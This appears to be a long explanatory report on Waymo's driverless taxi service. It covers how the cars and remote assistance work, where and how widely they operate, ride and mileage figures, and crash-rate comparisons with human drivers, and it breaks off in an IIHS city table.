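# Waymo's driverless taxis and what the public knows and believes about them

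## What a driverless taxi is, and what a gap in perception could mean

Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs taxis that have no human driver. They give over half a million rides a week across more than a dozen US metropolitan areas. People often say that the public has not noticed how far this has gone, or does not believe it. Whether they are right depends on what the cars actually do and what counts as noticing.

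### A ride from start to finish

Passengers book a ride in Waymo's phone app, much as they would with Uber or Lyft. They enter a destination and see a price for the trip, which stays the same even if the car has to take another route, according to Waymo's *Frequently Asked Questions*. In Austin and Atlanta, people book through Uber instead.

Members of the public can use the app to hail a car only inside the *service area*, a mapped zone. Tech Brew (2021), reporting from suburban Phoenix, described its edge as a hard geofence. Destinations must be inside the area too. In Axios' *What it's like to ride in a Waymo robotaxi* (2025), a reporter who took Waymos around Los Angeles had to move one drop-off by a block because it was just past the edge, and had to find another way to the airport.

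Waymo warns riders that its cars may not come to the door, because they stop where they can best manage the street. Roadworks, parked cars or a red curb can mean a short walk at either end of the trip. Waymo's *Hailing your trip* describes the rest of the routine. The passenger unlocks the car with the app before a countdown runs out. If nobody turns up, the car leaves and the company may charge a fee. Up to four people get in, and someone presses a start button. If nobody presses it, a support worker eventually calls into the car. Once started, the car drives to the drop-off point with the driver's seat empty, then goes to another passenger or a parking space.

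### How the car drives

Waymo divides the software's job into working out where the car is, what is around it, what will happen next and what the car should do.

The software relies on a map for much of the first part. Before the service starts in a new place, employees manually drive sensor-equipped cars down each street (Waymo, 2020), and the company turns the recordings into a detailed map that includes lane lines, traffic signals and speed limits. On the road, the software matches live sensor readings against the map to locate the car, so it does not have to depend on GPS, which can drop out. Because the map already contains everything that stays put, the sensors mostly have to detect what moves or has changed.

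Those sensors are designed to overlap. Lidar times the return of laser pulses to build a three-dimensional picture with accurate distances, in daylight or darkness. Cameras pick up what lasers cannot, such as the color of a traffic light. Radar measures distance and speed, even in rain, fog and snow. Waymo (2026) says the car's microphones can often pick up a siren and its direction of travel before the emergency vehicle comes into view. The older fleet's Jaguars carry 29 cameras each. The newest equipment, which Waymo is introducing on a purpose-built taxi called the Ojai, uses fewer than half as many, at higher resolution.

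A computer in the car then identifies the objects, predicts several paths that each might take, and picks a speed, lane and trajectory. Waymo says the car also has a second computer that can bring it to a safe stop if the first one fails, as well as duplicate steering, braking and power. All of this is the company's description of its own design, which doesn't prove that the car drives safely but does establish that the driving happens on board.

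### Level 4, and the cars people can buy

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation by level. Waymo's cars are Level 4, the highest level in use today. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) explain in *Rise of the machines*, a crash study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, that a Level 4 vehicle does all of the driving and needs no human driver present, but only within set conditions, such as a particular place or kind of weather. A Level 4 car may still have a human supervisor during testing. Waymo calls driving without a supervisor "rider-only", but Teoh and colleagues prefer "driverless operation" because many of those trips have no rider either.

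The conditions depend partly on engineering and partly on permission. A Waymo filing to California regulators includes a map of the territory that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles approved for the company's driverless service in November 2025. So a Level 4 taxi that works very well in San Francisco is no use to someone in a town that Waymo has not mapped or has no permission to serve.

*Driver assistance* systems steer and brake, but a human stays responsible and must watch the road, which puts them at Level 2 or below. Ordinary buyers can get them almost anywhere. Kelley Blue Book, a car-buying guide, wrote in about 2024 that no car on sale in the United States could drive itself. The closest was a Mercedes system, legal in two states, that let drivers look away from the road on certain highways, in daylight, below 40 miles per hour. The guide also complained that carmakers give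 driver assistance misleading names. The best-known example is Tesla's "Full Self-Driving." Someone can supervise that software in their own car every day without ever having been inside a Level 4 vehicle.

### The people behind the driverless car

Driverless taxis still get help from people. When the software meets a situation it cannot resolve, the car sends a question to *remote assistance*, staff who advise stuck cars from a distance. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compared this to phoning a friend. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the staff answer specific requests rather than watching cars continuously, and the software can reject their answers. In February 2026, about 70 of them were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for roughly every 43 cars. That ratio makes it very unlikely that staff are secretly driving the cars.

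A passenger may be unable to tell whether the car or a remote agent solved a problem. In *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin describes sitting in a Waymo that had stopped behind a construction dumpster in San Francisco. The car started to move just before a remote agent came on the line, and Slotkin still does not know whether the agent helped.

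Critics dispute the line between advising a car and driving it. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reported that the agents work in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, and that only a special US team, which handles crashes and other incidents, could move a stopped vehicle. Phil Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that a single input can be enough to make someone a driver. By that reasoning, a Waymo awaiting help arguably drops to Level 2 for some tens of seconds and then returns to Level 4. This matters for the law, and perhaps for who is liable after a crash, but it doesn't mean that people drive the taxis by remote control.

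Remote help also has limits. During a shooting in Austin, a police officer had to climb into a Waymo, switch off the automation while talking to the company, and drive the car into a parking garage (Axios, *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators*, 2026). Waymo said the whole episode took less than three minutes. A 2026 report from Senator Markey's office, which had questioned seven companies about their remote staff, called these workers' role important and "little-understood". That seems fair. It is wrong to think that a hidden person drives the cars, or that the cars never need human help.

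### From one suburb to a dozen cities

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. It opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and in the summer of 2021 Tech Brew's reporter knew of no other place in the country where such taxis picked up customers. The service then covered only parts of the suburbs of Chandler, Tempe and Mesa. Teoh and colleagues date its expansion to San Francisco to 2022 and to Los Angeles to 2023. Uber and Cruise shut down their own programs after crashes involving pedestrians. Waymo (2024) reported more than 4 million driverless rides in 2024 and a little over 5 million in its whole history, so about four-fifths of them took place that year.

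The wider expansion came in 2025 and 2026. In June 2026, Waymo listed Dallas, Houston, Nashville and San Antonio as places where it was still letting riders in gradually. By August, the first three were open to anyone with the app. San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa joined them on October 14, as Waymo announced in *From the road* (2026), bringing the total to six cities fully opened in about four months. The company also began to add freeway trips in stages, with interruptions. Because the service changed so quickly, a careful newspaper reader's accurate picture of it in the spring could have been out of date by the end of October.

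### Who says the public is behind

In Slow Boring's *Self-driving cars are underhyped*, published no later than May 2024, Matthew Yglesias wrote that people "don't seem to realize" that driverless taxis exist and that they can ride in one. He said years of broken promises had left most people thinking the technology would always be ten years away. Kelsey Piper similarly wrote in The Argument's *Please let the robots have this one* that self-driving cars are "still a hypothetical" to most of the country.

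Neither Yglesias nor Piper measures what people know. Yglesias reports an impression. Piper has a poll from September 2025, but it covered whether respondents wanted their own towns to allow or ban the cars, and a person can know all about Waymo and still want it banned. Slotkin complains instead that strong safety data has not produced trust, because being safe and feeling safe are separate things. So there are at least two claims, one about ignorance and one about distrust, and evidence for the first is not evidence for the second.

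A gap in perception could also mean that nothing much is wrong. Domonoske and Schmitz (2026), in *Are robotaxis finally here?*, report for NPR that driverless taxis have arrived, but only in some cities, so someone in rural Vermont who thinks of them as something that happens elsewhere is correct.

### Five questions instead of one

Survey researchers already make some of these distinctions. *America meets the self-driving car* (Batur and Pendyala) distinguishes people who have heard of the cars from those who have seen one and those who have ridden in one. *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, treats having ridden separately from being comfortable with the idea. A slightly fuller list is awareness, experience, comfort, safety belief and expectation. Each may or may not involve a fact that people could get wrong. If it doesn't,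 a disappointing number may be a sales problem for Waymo, but it doesn't mean anyone is mistaken.

Awareness, meaning having heard of the service, is the easiest case. The cars exist, nobody sits at the wheel, and the public can pay to ride. Someone who thinks every such car still carries a safety driver has a false belief, while someone who has never heard of Waymo is uninformed. Both are gaps, and Yglesias had the second in mind. Beliefs can also be out of date. It was right in July 2021 to say that the service ran only in the Phoenix suburbs, but that is badly wrong now. Survey wording can also create a gap where there was none, since a person who hears "self-driving car" may think of cars for sale and answer about those instead.

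Experience is whether someone has ridden in a Waymo. It is a fact about the person rather than a belief, so a low number cannot be a misperception, and it means little without knowing how many people had the chance to ride. Even people who had the chance may have had good reason not to. Yglesias pointed out that without freeways a Waymo was usually slower than an Uber, so someone in 2024 could know all about Waymo and still reasonably choose an Uber.

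Claims of a perception gap are most often mistaken when they concern comfort, meaning willingness to ride in the cars or share the road with them. Comfort is a preference, and it reveals a mistake only where it rests on a false belief and would change if the belief did. Slotkin knew the facts and still felt uneasy. A month after arguing in *The New York Times* that resistance to these cars was costing lives, Slotkin sat behind that dumpster and found it hard to shake the feeling that the car was broken. Other objections don't depend on safety. Slotkin concedes that worry about drivers' jobs "isn't a misperception", and no crash statistic can resolve it. Views on whether a city should ban the cars also belong with comfort, since they mix safety with jobs, traffic and dislike of large companies.

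A safety belief, by contrast, can be true or false. If someone thinks that Waymo's cars crash more often than human drivers on the same streets, we can check that against evidence, and Teoh and colleagues find that they crash less often. But that finding covers only the driverless vehicles they studied, and survey questions rarely specify the vehicles so carefully. In The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, Piper objects to lumping Waymo in with other companies' vehicles, and likens it to judging a Boeing 737 by the record of a one-engine Cessna. Similarly, a respondent who says that "self-driving cars" are dangerous, with Cruise or a badly supervised Tesla in mind, may be right about those cars. A belief counts as a gap in perception only if it is about the cars that the evidence covers. An answer of "not sure" should not count as a false belief either.

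Expectation is a forecast of how far and how fast the cars will spread, so it generally can't be judged right or wrong yet. However, a person who predicts that the first driverless taxi will arrive in ten years is wrong about the present, and that error belongs under awareness. Otherwise, modest expectations are easy to defend. The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* compares fewer than 4,000 robotaxis, including Tesla's and Zoox's, with 285 million registered vehicles, or about one in 71,000. Waymo says its Arizona factory is building toward a capacity of tens of thousands of cars a year. If it made 50,000 a year for a decade and none were retired, the fleet would still be less than one vehicle in five hundred, though a busy taxi covers far more miles than a family car. By then, people could reasonably expect to see driverless taxis everywhere in a large city and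 none in a small town.

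## Ride counts: where Waymo operates and how much it carries

As of early December 2026, the public can ride in driverless Waymos in 15 metropolitan areas, ten of which Waymo entered this year. The company announces every launch and occasionally gives a rounded number of weekly rides, but it does not publish the number of cars in each city. Some of the figures below therefore come from Waymo or regulators, and others are outside estimates, which are less reliable.

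### The fifteen areas

The launch dates and access rules in this table come from Waymo's announcements and press reports. The areas and car numbers are second-hand estimates from Herger's blog post of September 1, *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (2026). Herger credits Bloomberg with trying to work out the figures but names Waymo as the source below the post's own table, just after writing that Waymo keeps exact fleet sizes secret. An asterisk marks a zone that Waymo enlarged in late October, after Herger's post.

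| Area | First public rides | Who can ride | Square miles | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 2020 | Anyone | 350 | Over 500 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | Late 2022 | Anyone | Over 330* | Over 1,200 |
| Los Angeles | 2023, commercially from March 2024 | Anyone | Over 120* | Over 900 |
| Austin | 2025 | Uber customers | 150 | Over 300 |
| Atlanta | 2025 | Uber customers | Over 100 | Over 200 |
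| Miami | January 2026 | Anyone | 100 | Over 200 |
| Dallas | February 2026 | Anyone since August 4 | 50 | 100 |
| Houston | February 2026 | Anyone since August 20 | 50 | Over 50 |
| San Antonio | February 2026 | Anyone since October 14 | Over 60 | Dozens |
| Orlando | February 2026 | Anyone | 60* | Over 50 |
| Nashville | April 2026 | Anyone since the summer | 60* | Over 100 |
| Denver | September 1, 2026 | Invited users | 60 | Dozens |
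| San Diego | September 1, 2026 | Anyone since October 14 | 50* | Dozens |
| Tampa | September 1, 2026 | Anyone since October 14 | 50 | Dozens |
| Las Vegas | September 14, 2026 | General public, according to the press | No estimate | No estimate |

The October expansion added nearly 250 square miles across the five starred areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). The Los Angeles zone now extends down the coast to Torrance, and San Diego's reaches north to La Jolla. Adding those miles to Herger's figures gives about 1,840 square miles excluding Las Vegas, a little less than the land area of Delaware. Electrek (2026) estimated roughly 1,100 square miles for April. If both estimates are about right, the territory grew by two-thirds in half a year.

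Even so, people in these metropolitan areas may live outside the service area. Before October, the Los Angeles zone covered about 120 square miles of a county of roughly 4,000.

The access information in the table goes out of date fastest. Waymo usually begins by inviting people from a waiting list and opens the app to everyone later. In Dallas that took about six months, during which Waymo carried nearly 150,000 riders from the list. In San Diego and Tampa it took only six weeks. Service in Denver started on the same day as in those two cities, but Waymo's October announcement that they were open to everyone didn't include Denver, so it is probably still invitation-only. In Phoenix and Nashville, teenagers from 13 to 17 can hail a car themselves through an account linked to a parent's or guardian's.

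Even the trade press has misreported who can ride. When the first riders got into cars in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, Electrek wrote that "now anyone can hail a ride". Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026) said only that the company would steadily let in more people as it worked toward opening to everyone. A Denver resident who trusted Electrek would have been understandably misinformed. It is also unclear who can ride in Las Vegas. KSL's *Waymo to bring autonomous ride-hailing to Las Vegas* and Herger's *Waymo Launches Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas* (2026) both described that launch as open to the general public, which could mean anyone with the app or anyone who had reached the top of the waiting list. The zone takes in the Strip as far as Sahara Avenue, and most of the cars there are Ojais, the new purpose-built taxis.

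### Why reports give 13, 14 or 15 places

Counts of Waymo's cities differ mostly because they were made on different dates. InsideEVs' *Waymo's Expansion Is Leaving Tesla In The Dust* counted ten metropolitan areas in February, when Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando opened together. Nashville brought the total to 11, and Quartz (2026) listed 11 cities by name in July. Waymo's own count rose to 14 on September 1 with Denver, San Diego and Tampa, and to 15 two weeks later with Las Vegas.

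Counts of Waymo's service areas differ partly because of San José. In a September 1 post, Herger wrote that Waymo served 13 metropolitan areas, printed a table with 14, and then said the true number was 15 because San José should count separately. With Las Vegas, Herger's total rose to 16. But *Waymo robotaxis are now operating in 10 US cities* describes a San Francisco zone that runs down Highway 101 through a string of towns to San José, so it makes more sense to count the Bay Area once.

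The number 13 is harder to explain. On November 17, Aguilar Prieto (2026) wrote in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that Waymo had used freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, and attributed this to the company. The next day, Potter put the number of areas at 15 in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, which covered the same pause. Waymo can't have reached 13 by leaving out the two cities where people book through Uber, because one of them, Austin, is among the five where it used freeways. Waymo may be counting only the places it has declared open to everyone, which would exclude Denver and Las Vegas and leave 13, but this is a guess.

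Some lists of the cities Waymo serves wrongly include a few more. S&P Global (2025) wrote that Waymo began "serving Detroit" in November 2025. Almost a year later, Kast and Grainer (2026) reported in *Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit* that Waymo had just begun testing cars there without anyone at the wheel. When California approved service in Sacramento in August, CBS News reported in *Waymo approved to start rides in Sacramento, San Diego* (2026) that rides would come in the future.

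### How many cars

Waymo's total fleet size is easier to determine than its fleet size in any one city, because companies must tell the federal government how many vehicles they are recalling. Waymo had about 1,500 cars in May 2025 and 2,500 that November, according to S&P Global. It reported 3,000 in February 2026. FutureSearch, a forecasting site that collects such figures, gives 3,871 for June 2026 and, from recall filings, 4,488 for November 2026. The fleet tripled in a year and a half, but grew only about 16% in the last five months.

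Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo launches robotaxi service in Las Vegas*, used safety filings to estimate that Waymo already had about 4,000 cars in May, slightly more than FutureSearch's figure for June. The difference may be rounding. A recall can include cars that the public never rides in, such as those still testing in Detroit, so 4,488 is probably somewhat more than the number of working taxis.

Figures for individual cities are less reliable. Vital City, a New York policy journal, maps Waymo's operations, and its *Methodology* warns that the numbers in circulation for Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta are extrapolations that Waymo has never confirmed. Vital City found no reliable public estimate for Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio or Orlando. Herger's post gives only "dozens" for San Antonio but has numbers for the other four, so either Bloomberg learned something new by September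 or somebody guessed. The minimums in Herger's table add up to 3,600, plus "dozens" in each of four cities. That total is roughly consistent with the national fleet, but so are many other ways of dividing the cars among the cities.

### Weekly rides, according to Waymo

In May 2023, Waymo had tens of thousands of people on its San Francisco waiting list and described the size of its service only in "thousands" (Waymo, 2023). The usual figure for that year is about 10,000 rides a week. By August 2024, Waymo was providing "well over 50,000" paid rides a week in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix (Waymo, 2024). The weekly total passed 250,000 in April 2025, was above 400,000 in early February 2026 and passed 500,000 in late March.

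That is a fiftyfold increase in about three years. Rides grew about fivefold in the eight months before April 2025, then took eleven months to double.

The announced weekly ride figure stopped changing after March. FutureSearch notes that Alphabet gave no weekly figure with its July or October results, and that a Waymo spokesperson was still saying "over half a million" on November 17. In July, Alphabet's chief executive mentioned the new Ojai and said it would welcome more riders, but gave no number of rides (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*).

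Waymo has used the same phrase to describe its ridership for eight months. It often delays releasing new numbers, so weekly trips could have risen well past 500,000 without the public knowing. But if Waymo had reached 750,000, it would have had good reason to tell its investors, especially since it has a public target to meet. *Waymo’s robotaxi expansion accelerates with 3 new cities* (Korosec, 2025) quoted co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana telling an audience to expect a million trips a week by the end of 2026. With under four weeks left, nothing suggests that Waymo is close. FutureSearch thinks the true number is between 550,000 and 700,000, and gives about a one-in-ten chance that the next official figure will be above 880,000.

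### What California makes Waymo report

California is the exception to this guesswork. The state's Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services, requires driverless taxi companies to file ride and mileage data every quarter, so Waymo can't choose which periods to report. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyzes the figures for the third quarter of 2026, compiled by the site Robotaxi Tracker.

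Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, an average of about 357,000 a week. It was the company's busiest month in the state, with 50% more rides than in September 2025.

Waymo gave 4.08 million rides from July through September, 3% fewer than in the previous three months. Hubbard calculated that weekly rides averaged about 288,000 in July and August, down from 315,000 in June, before rising 24% in September. September's record followed the two weakest months since at least the spring.

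The filings count driverless rides, while Waymo's announcements count paid ones, and the two may differ slightly. The filings also make the service look more widespread than it is. The latest one lists 6,298 census tracts in 18 counties, up from 1,796 tracts in five, because the commission approved a much larger territory in August. Hubbard calls the longer list a statement of intent. The number of trips in each tract is redacted, so nobody can tell from the filing which tracts have had any Waymo customers.

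### The summer dip and the argument about growth

Hubbard's newsletter, The Driverless Digest, had been following a slowdown since the first quarter. Its first analysis found that growth in California was slowing. Matthew Raifman then argued there that the growth curve was flattening, but that weak demand alone didn't explain it. A third article found that weekly trips fell in May and June, and suggested that this might be because Waymo stopped using freeways that spring, since a Waymo that avoids freeways is often slower than an Uber.

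If the freeway pause caused the decline, both the number of trips and their average length should have recovered after the cars began returning to freeways at the end of July. The next filing showed that both did. The average ride with a passenger aboard rose from 3.93 miles in the second quarter to 4.25 in the third.

That supports the freeway explanation but doesn't settle it. Waymo didn't use freeways for part of the third quarter, yet the average trip that quarter was longer than in May, so something else must have lengthened trips. Hubbard suggests airport trips and a larger service area. Ridership was also weak in the summer of 2025, which Raifman attributed to the Los Angeles protests, but two weak summers in a row could be partly seasonal. Waymo left the freeways again in November, and if rides fall and trips get shorter this winter, the case for the freeway explanation will be much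 stronger.

Whatever caused the dip, growth in California since the spring has been modest. September's weekly rate was only about 8% above the previous peak of 330,400 in April. Much of the 50% rise over the year had already happened by April, so people can cite accurate figures from the same filing to call Waymo's growth either explosive or stalled.

### Cars with nobody in them

Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter, 18% more than in the second, but gave slightly fewer rides. They had no passenger aboard for 47.9% of those miles, up from 41.1%.

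More than four-fifths of the miles Waymo added between the second and third quarters carried nobody, a starker change than those percentages suggest. The second quarter's total works out to about 28.2 million miles, of which 11.6 million were empty. In the third quarter, the total rose by roughly 5 million miles, and empty miles reached about 16 million. The fleet now drives a little over eight miles for each ride, about half of them with a customer.

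Some empty driving is unavoidable, since a taxi has to get to its next passenger. But the miles that Waymo drove with no ride assigned rose by 50% in one quarter. Hubbard suggests that Waymo may have added cars faster than customers, driven around new territory before opening it, or spread its fleet badly while freeway service was only partly restored. All three could be true. The share of miles with a passenger had climbed from 45% to about 58% as the service matured, but it fell by around half of that gain in the latest quarter.

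Because Waymo's cars often drive empty, growth in mileage is poor evidence of growth in rides. FutureSearch reports that Waymo's weekly driverless miles nationwide rose from about 3.9 million in the second quarter to 6 million by November 24, and treats this as a sign that rides have grown too. They probably have, but the California filing shows how much mileage can rise while rides fall. Empty driving also makes the cars more visible than the ride count implies. A pedestrian in Los Angeles who watches a Waymo go past will often see an empty car, and could easily conclude that hardly anybody uses the service.

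### California's share of the national total

Dividing California's 357,000 weekly rides by the 500,000 that Waymo reports nationally gives the state a 71% share. That is almost certainly too high, because the national figure is a minimum from March, while the California figure is an exact count from a record month.

In April, Waymo provided 330,400 rides a week in California, or 66% of the 500,000 it had just announced nationwide. That left about 170,000 a week for the rest of the country. Waymo has since started service in three more places outside California and opened several others to everyone, so the number of rides outside the state is probably higher now.

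The number of rides nationwide can also be estimated from the size of the fleet. In Herger's table, California has at least 2,100 of roughly 3,800 cars, or 55%. If cars were equally busy everywhere, California's 357,000 rides would imply about 650,000 across the country. California's share of mileage is similar, at about 2.2 million of the 3.9 million miles Waymo drove each week in the second quarter, or 56%. But cars are probably not equally busy everywhere. A car in Denver that serves only invited users has fewer possible customers than one in San Francisco, so 650,000 is more likely to be too high than too low.

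A reasonable estimate for September is therefore 550,000 to 650,000 rides a week, 55% to 65% of them in California.

### The claim of 4 million trips a month

Herger's headline suggested 4 million trips a month, or about 920,000 a week. That would be nearly double the figure Waymo gives and close to the company's target of a million.

Herger started from 1.4 million rides a month in the San Francisco Bay Area and multiplied by about three, because the area has just under a third of Waymo's cars. The multiplication works if cars are equally busy everywhere, but the starting figure can't be right. Waymo had never given more than 1.53 million rides a month in all of California. If 1.4 million of those had been in the Bay Area, the 900 or more cars in Los Angeles would have shared about 130,000 at most, or roughly five rides a day per car, compared with nearly 40 in San Francisco.

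The 1.4 million looks like California's total, since April's rate of 330,400 rides a week comes to about that over 30 days. Dividing it by California's 55% share of the fleet gives about 2.5 million rides a month nationally, or some 580,000 a week, which is consistent with the other figures. The headline therefore probably overstated Waymo's ridership by more than half because of one mislabeled number.

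### Tesla, Zoox and the other operators

Waymo dominates driverless taxis in the United States. The New Republic counted fewer than 4,000 robotaxis from all companies, and Waymo's fleet alone is about that size, so other companies have very few. Axios' *Robotaxis are spreading across the U.S* (2025) called Waymo "the industry's 800-pound gorilla", but said the cars were still mostly a novelty outside Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco.

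Tesla is the rival people are most likely to have heard of, and the hardest to compare with Waymo. When it launched its Robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, an employee rode in the front passenger seat, and in the Bay Area an employee sat behind the wheel. In January 2026 Tesla began sending out some of its Austin cars with no employee aboard. So whether a Tesla Robotaxi ride was driverless depends on where and when it took place. Lambert notes that Tesla's zone in Houston grew in October to about 250 square miles, five times the area Herger gives for Waymo there. But enlarging a zone costs far less than supplying enough cars to serve it, so its area doesn't show how easily people can get a ride.

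Zoox, which Amazon owns, is easier to compare with Waymo because its vehicles have no steering wheel, so nobody aboard could be driving. NeuronFeed reported in the summer that Zoox was preparing to launch in Austin and Miami later in the year, and described both Zoox and Tesla as expanding slowly.

The newest competitor is Hyundai's Motional, which this week began carrying Uber customers in Las Vegas with no one at the wheel (Broderick, 2026, *Uber, Motional launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas*). Uber customers may now be offered a driverless Motional in Las Vegas or a driverless Waymo in Atlanta, and might later remember only that they took an Uber.

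Waymo's ride counts are large for the United States, but China has services on a similar scale. Baidu reported that its driverless taxi service, Apollo Go, gave 3.1 million driverless rides in the third quarter of 2025 and more than 250,000 a week that October. Waymo gave about 2.7 million rides in California in the same quarter. The Chinese figures are more than a year old.

### How much of American driving this is

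Americans drive about 63 billion miles a week. In the spring, Waymo drove roughly 4 million miles a week, or 0.006% of the total, which is about one mile in every 16,000. In November, it drove 6 million miles a week, or one in every 10,500. If Waymo's cars run empty as often in other states as they do in California, its miles with a passenger make up about one in every 20,000.

Waymo's total mileage is also small compared with all driving in the United States. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver in its five largest markets, which is about as far as Americans collectively drive in 43 minutes.

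This comparison is a little unfair to Waymo. The 63 billion includes freight trucks, farm roads and long drives between cities, which a city taxi isn't meant to replace, and Waymo's share of taxi rides in San Francisco is far larger than its share of all driving. People who think driverless cars make up almost none of the country's traffic are still right, but they would be wrong to conclude that almost nobody rides in them. Waymo gives half a million rides a week, concentrated in a small area. The San Francisco and Los Angeles zones together have more than half of its cars.

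## Crash studies: how Waymo compares with human drivers

Waymo's cars do a tiny share of American driving, but they have covered enough miles for researchers to compare their crashes with those of human drivers. On city streets, they crash much less often than people driving in the same cities. Waymo's own analysis, which runs through June 2026, puts injury crashes 82% below the human rate. Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), using older data and a different method, found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police. The size of the advantage is less certain, and nobody can yet show that the cars kill fewer people.

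### How to compare two crash rates

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the number of miles driven. Waymo's crash count comes from reports required by the *Standing General Order*, a rule that the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, introduced in 2021. Companies must report a crash if the automation was on within 30 seconds of it. Until June 2025, they had to report any physical contact, so the reports include a car scraping its underside while entering a parking lot. The threshold is now closer to the one at which human drivers must call the police.

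The mileage figures come from Waymo because the order doesn't require companies to report them. No other company volunteers enough mileage data, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), so nobody can calculate a comparable rate for other companies' cars.

Data on human drivers' crashes come from police records. A fleet's crash rate counts the fleet's own cars, so it should be compared with the number of crashed vehicles per mile, not the number of crashes. When two human drivers collide, that is one crash but two crashed vehicles. Waymo gives national figures for 2022 of 5.9 million crashes, 10.5 million crashed vehicles and 3.2 trillion miles, which works out to 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Using the 1.9 would make Waymo look about 75% worse relative to human drivers than it is.

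Researchers then have to match the roads and places. Both Waymo and IIHS leave out freeways and use human crashes from the areas where the cars operate. Waymo goes further, because its taxis spend more time downtown than most drivers do. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, describe the method, which they developed at Waymo. They divide each county into cells of about half a square mile, work out the human crash rate in each cell, and average those rates according to where Waymo drives:

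human benchmark = sum of (Waymo's miles in each cell × human crash rate in that cell) ÷ Waymo's total miles

Suppose human drivers have two crashes per million miles in a quiet cell and six in a busy one, and split their driving evenly between the two. Their average is four. If Waymo does three-quarters of its driving in the busy cell, the benchmark rises to five, the rate we would expect from humans who drove where Waymo does.

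The last problem is that people don't report every crash to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of crashes with injuries go unreported. Waymo therefore divides the recorded rate of human injury crashes by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. IIHS instead keeps the recorded human rate and removes the Waymo crashes that a human driver probably wouldn't have reported.

### Waymo's analysis of 271 million miles

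Waymo's analysis covers its 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers. Over the full distance, that amounts to about 183 injury crashes, when human drivers would have had 1,024. These figures count every crash in which someone inside or outside the Waymo reported an injury, whoever was at fault.

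Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. Crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle were also 82% less frequent for Waymo, and that comparison uses no correction.

The largest reduction Waymo claims is 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. Its percentages imply three such crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers. Waymo counts a crash in this category only if it has obtained a police report confirming the injury's severity, so it may have missed some. But even if the true number were ten, it would still be 83% below the human figure.

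Waymo's advantage varies a lot by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and human drivers would have had 404. Seven Waymo crashes injured pedestrians, compared with 93 for human drivers, and nine injured cyclists, compared with 65. The gap is much narrower for rear-end crashes, in which a car that stops properly at a red light can still be hit by one that doesn't. Waymo had 88 rear-end crashes that caused injuries, and human drivers would have had 169.

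Waymo's safety record also seems to have held steady as the service grew. In March, Waymo (2026) reported 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 170 million miles, and in June Waymo (2026) reported the same percentage over 220 million. These totals are cumulative, so they could hide a recent worsening in safety, but more than a third of the miles date from the first half of 2026, so the percentage would have fallen if the cars had become much more dangerous this year.

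This analysis covers only five of the 15 metropolitan areas where Waymo carries passengers. It also leaves out crashes that a Waymo may have helped to cause without being touched, such as a collision between two cars swerving around it. The police data on human drivers leave out untouched vehicles too, so the comparison is consistent, but a car that often stops in awkward places could cause harm that neither rate would include.

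### The IIHS study

Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 through December 2024, covering every company. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then narrowed these to 736 by dropping incidents that happened off public roads, with the automation switched off, or without a real crash, along with two that had no usable description.

Three researchers read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had not carried expensive sensors and a company's name. They always counted crashes in which an airbag deployed, but usually not those in which a person complained of pain and then left the scene. Two of the three had to agree, and they discussed the remaining cases. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved a Waymo with no human driver.

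Those 64 crashes happened over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Allowing for chance, the true reduction was probably between 60% and 75%.

The result depends heavily on which crashes the researchers kept. They were confident about only 25 of the 64 and marked the other 39 "maybe". Counting just the 25 would put Waymo's crash rate 88% below the human rate. Before this sorting, there were 372 driverless Waymo crashes, or about 7.4 per million miles, nearly twice the human rate. So someone who divides the raw federal reports by Waymo's mileage will conclude that the cars are more dangerous than people, when most of those reports describe bumps and scrapes that human drivers never report.

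There is some evidence that the researchers sorted the crashes sensibly. Police involvement appears in the federal records for 68% of the crashes marked "yes", 42% of those marked "maybe" and 16% of those marked "no".

The results by city were less even:

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
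| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
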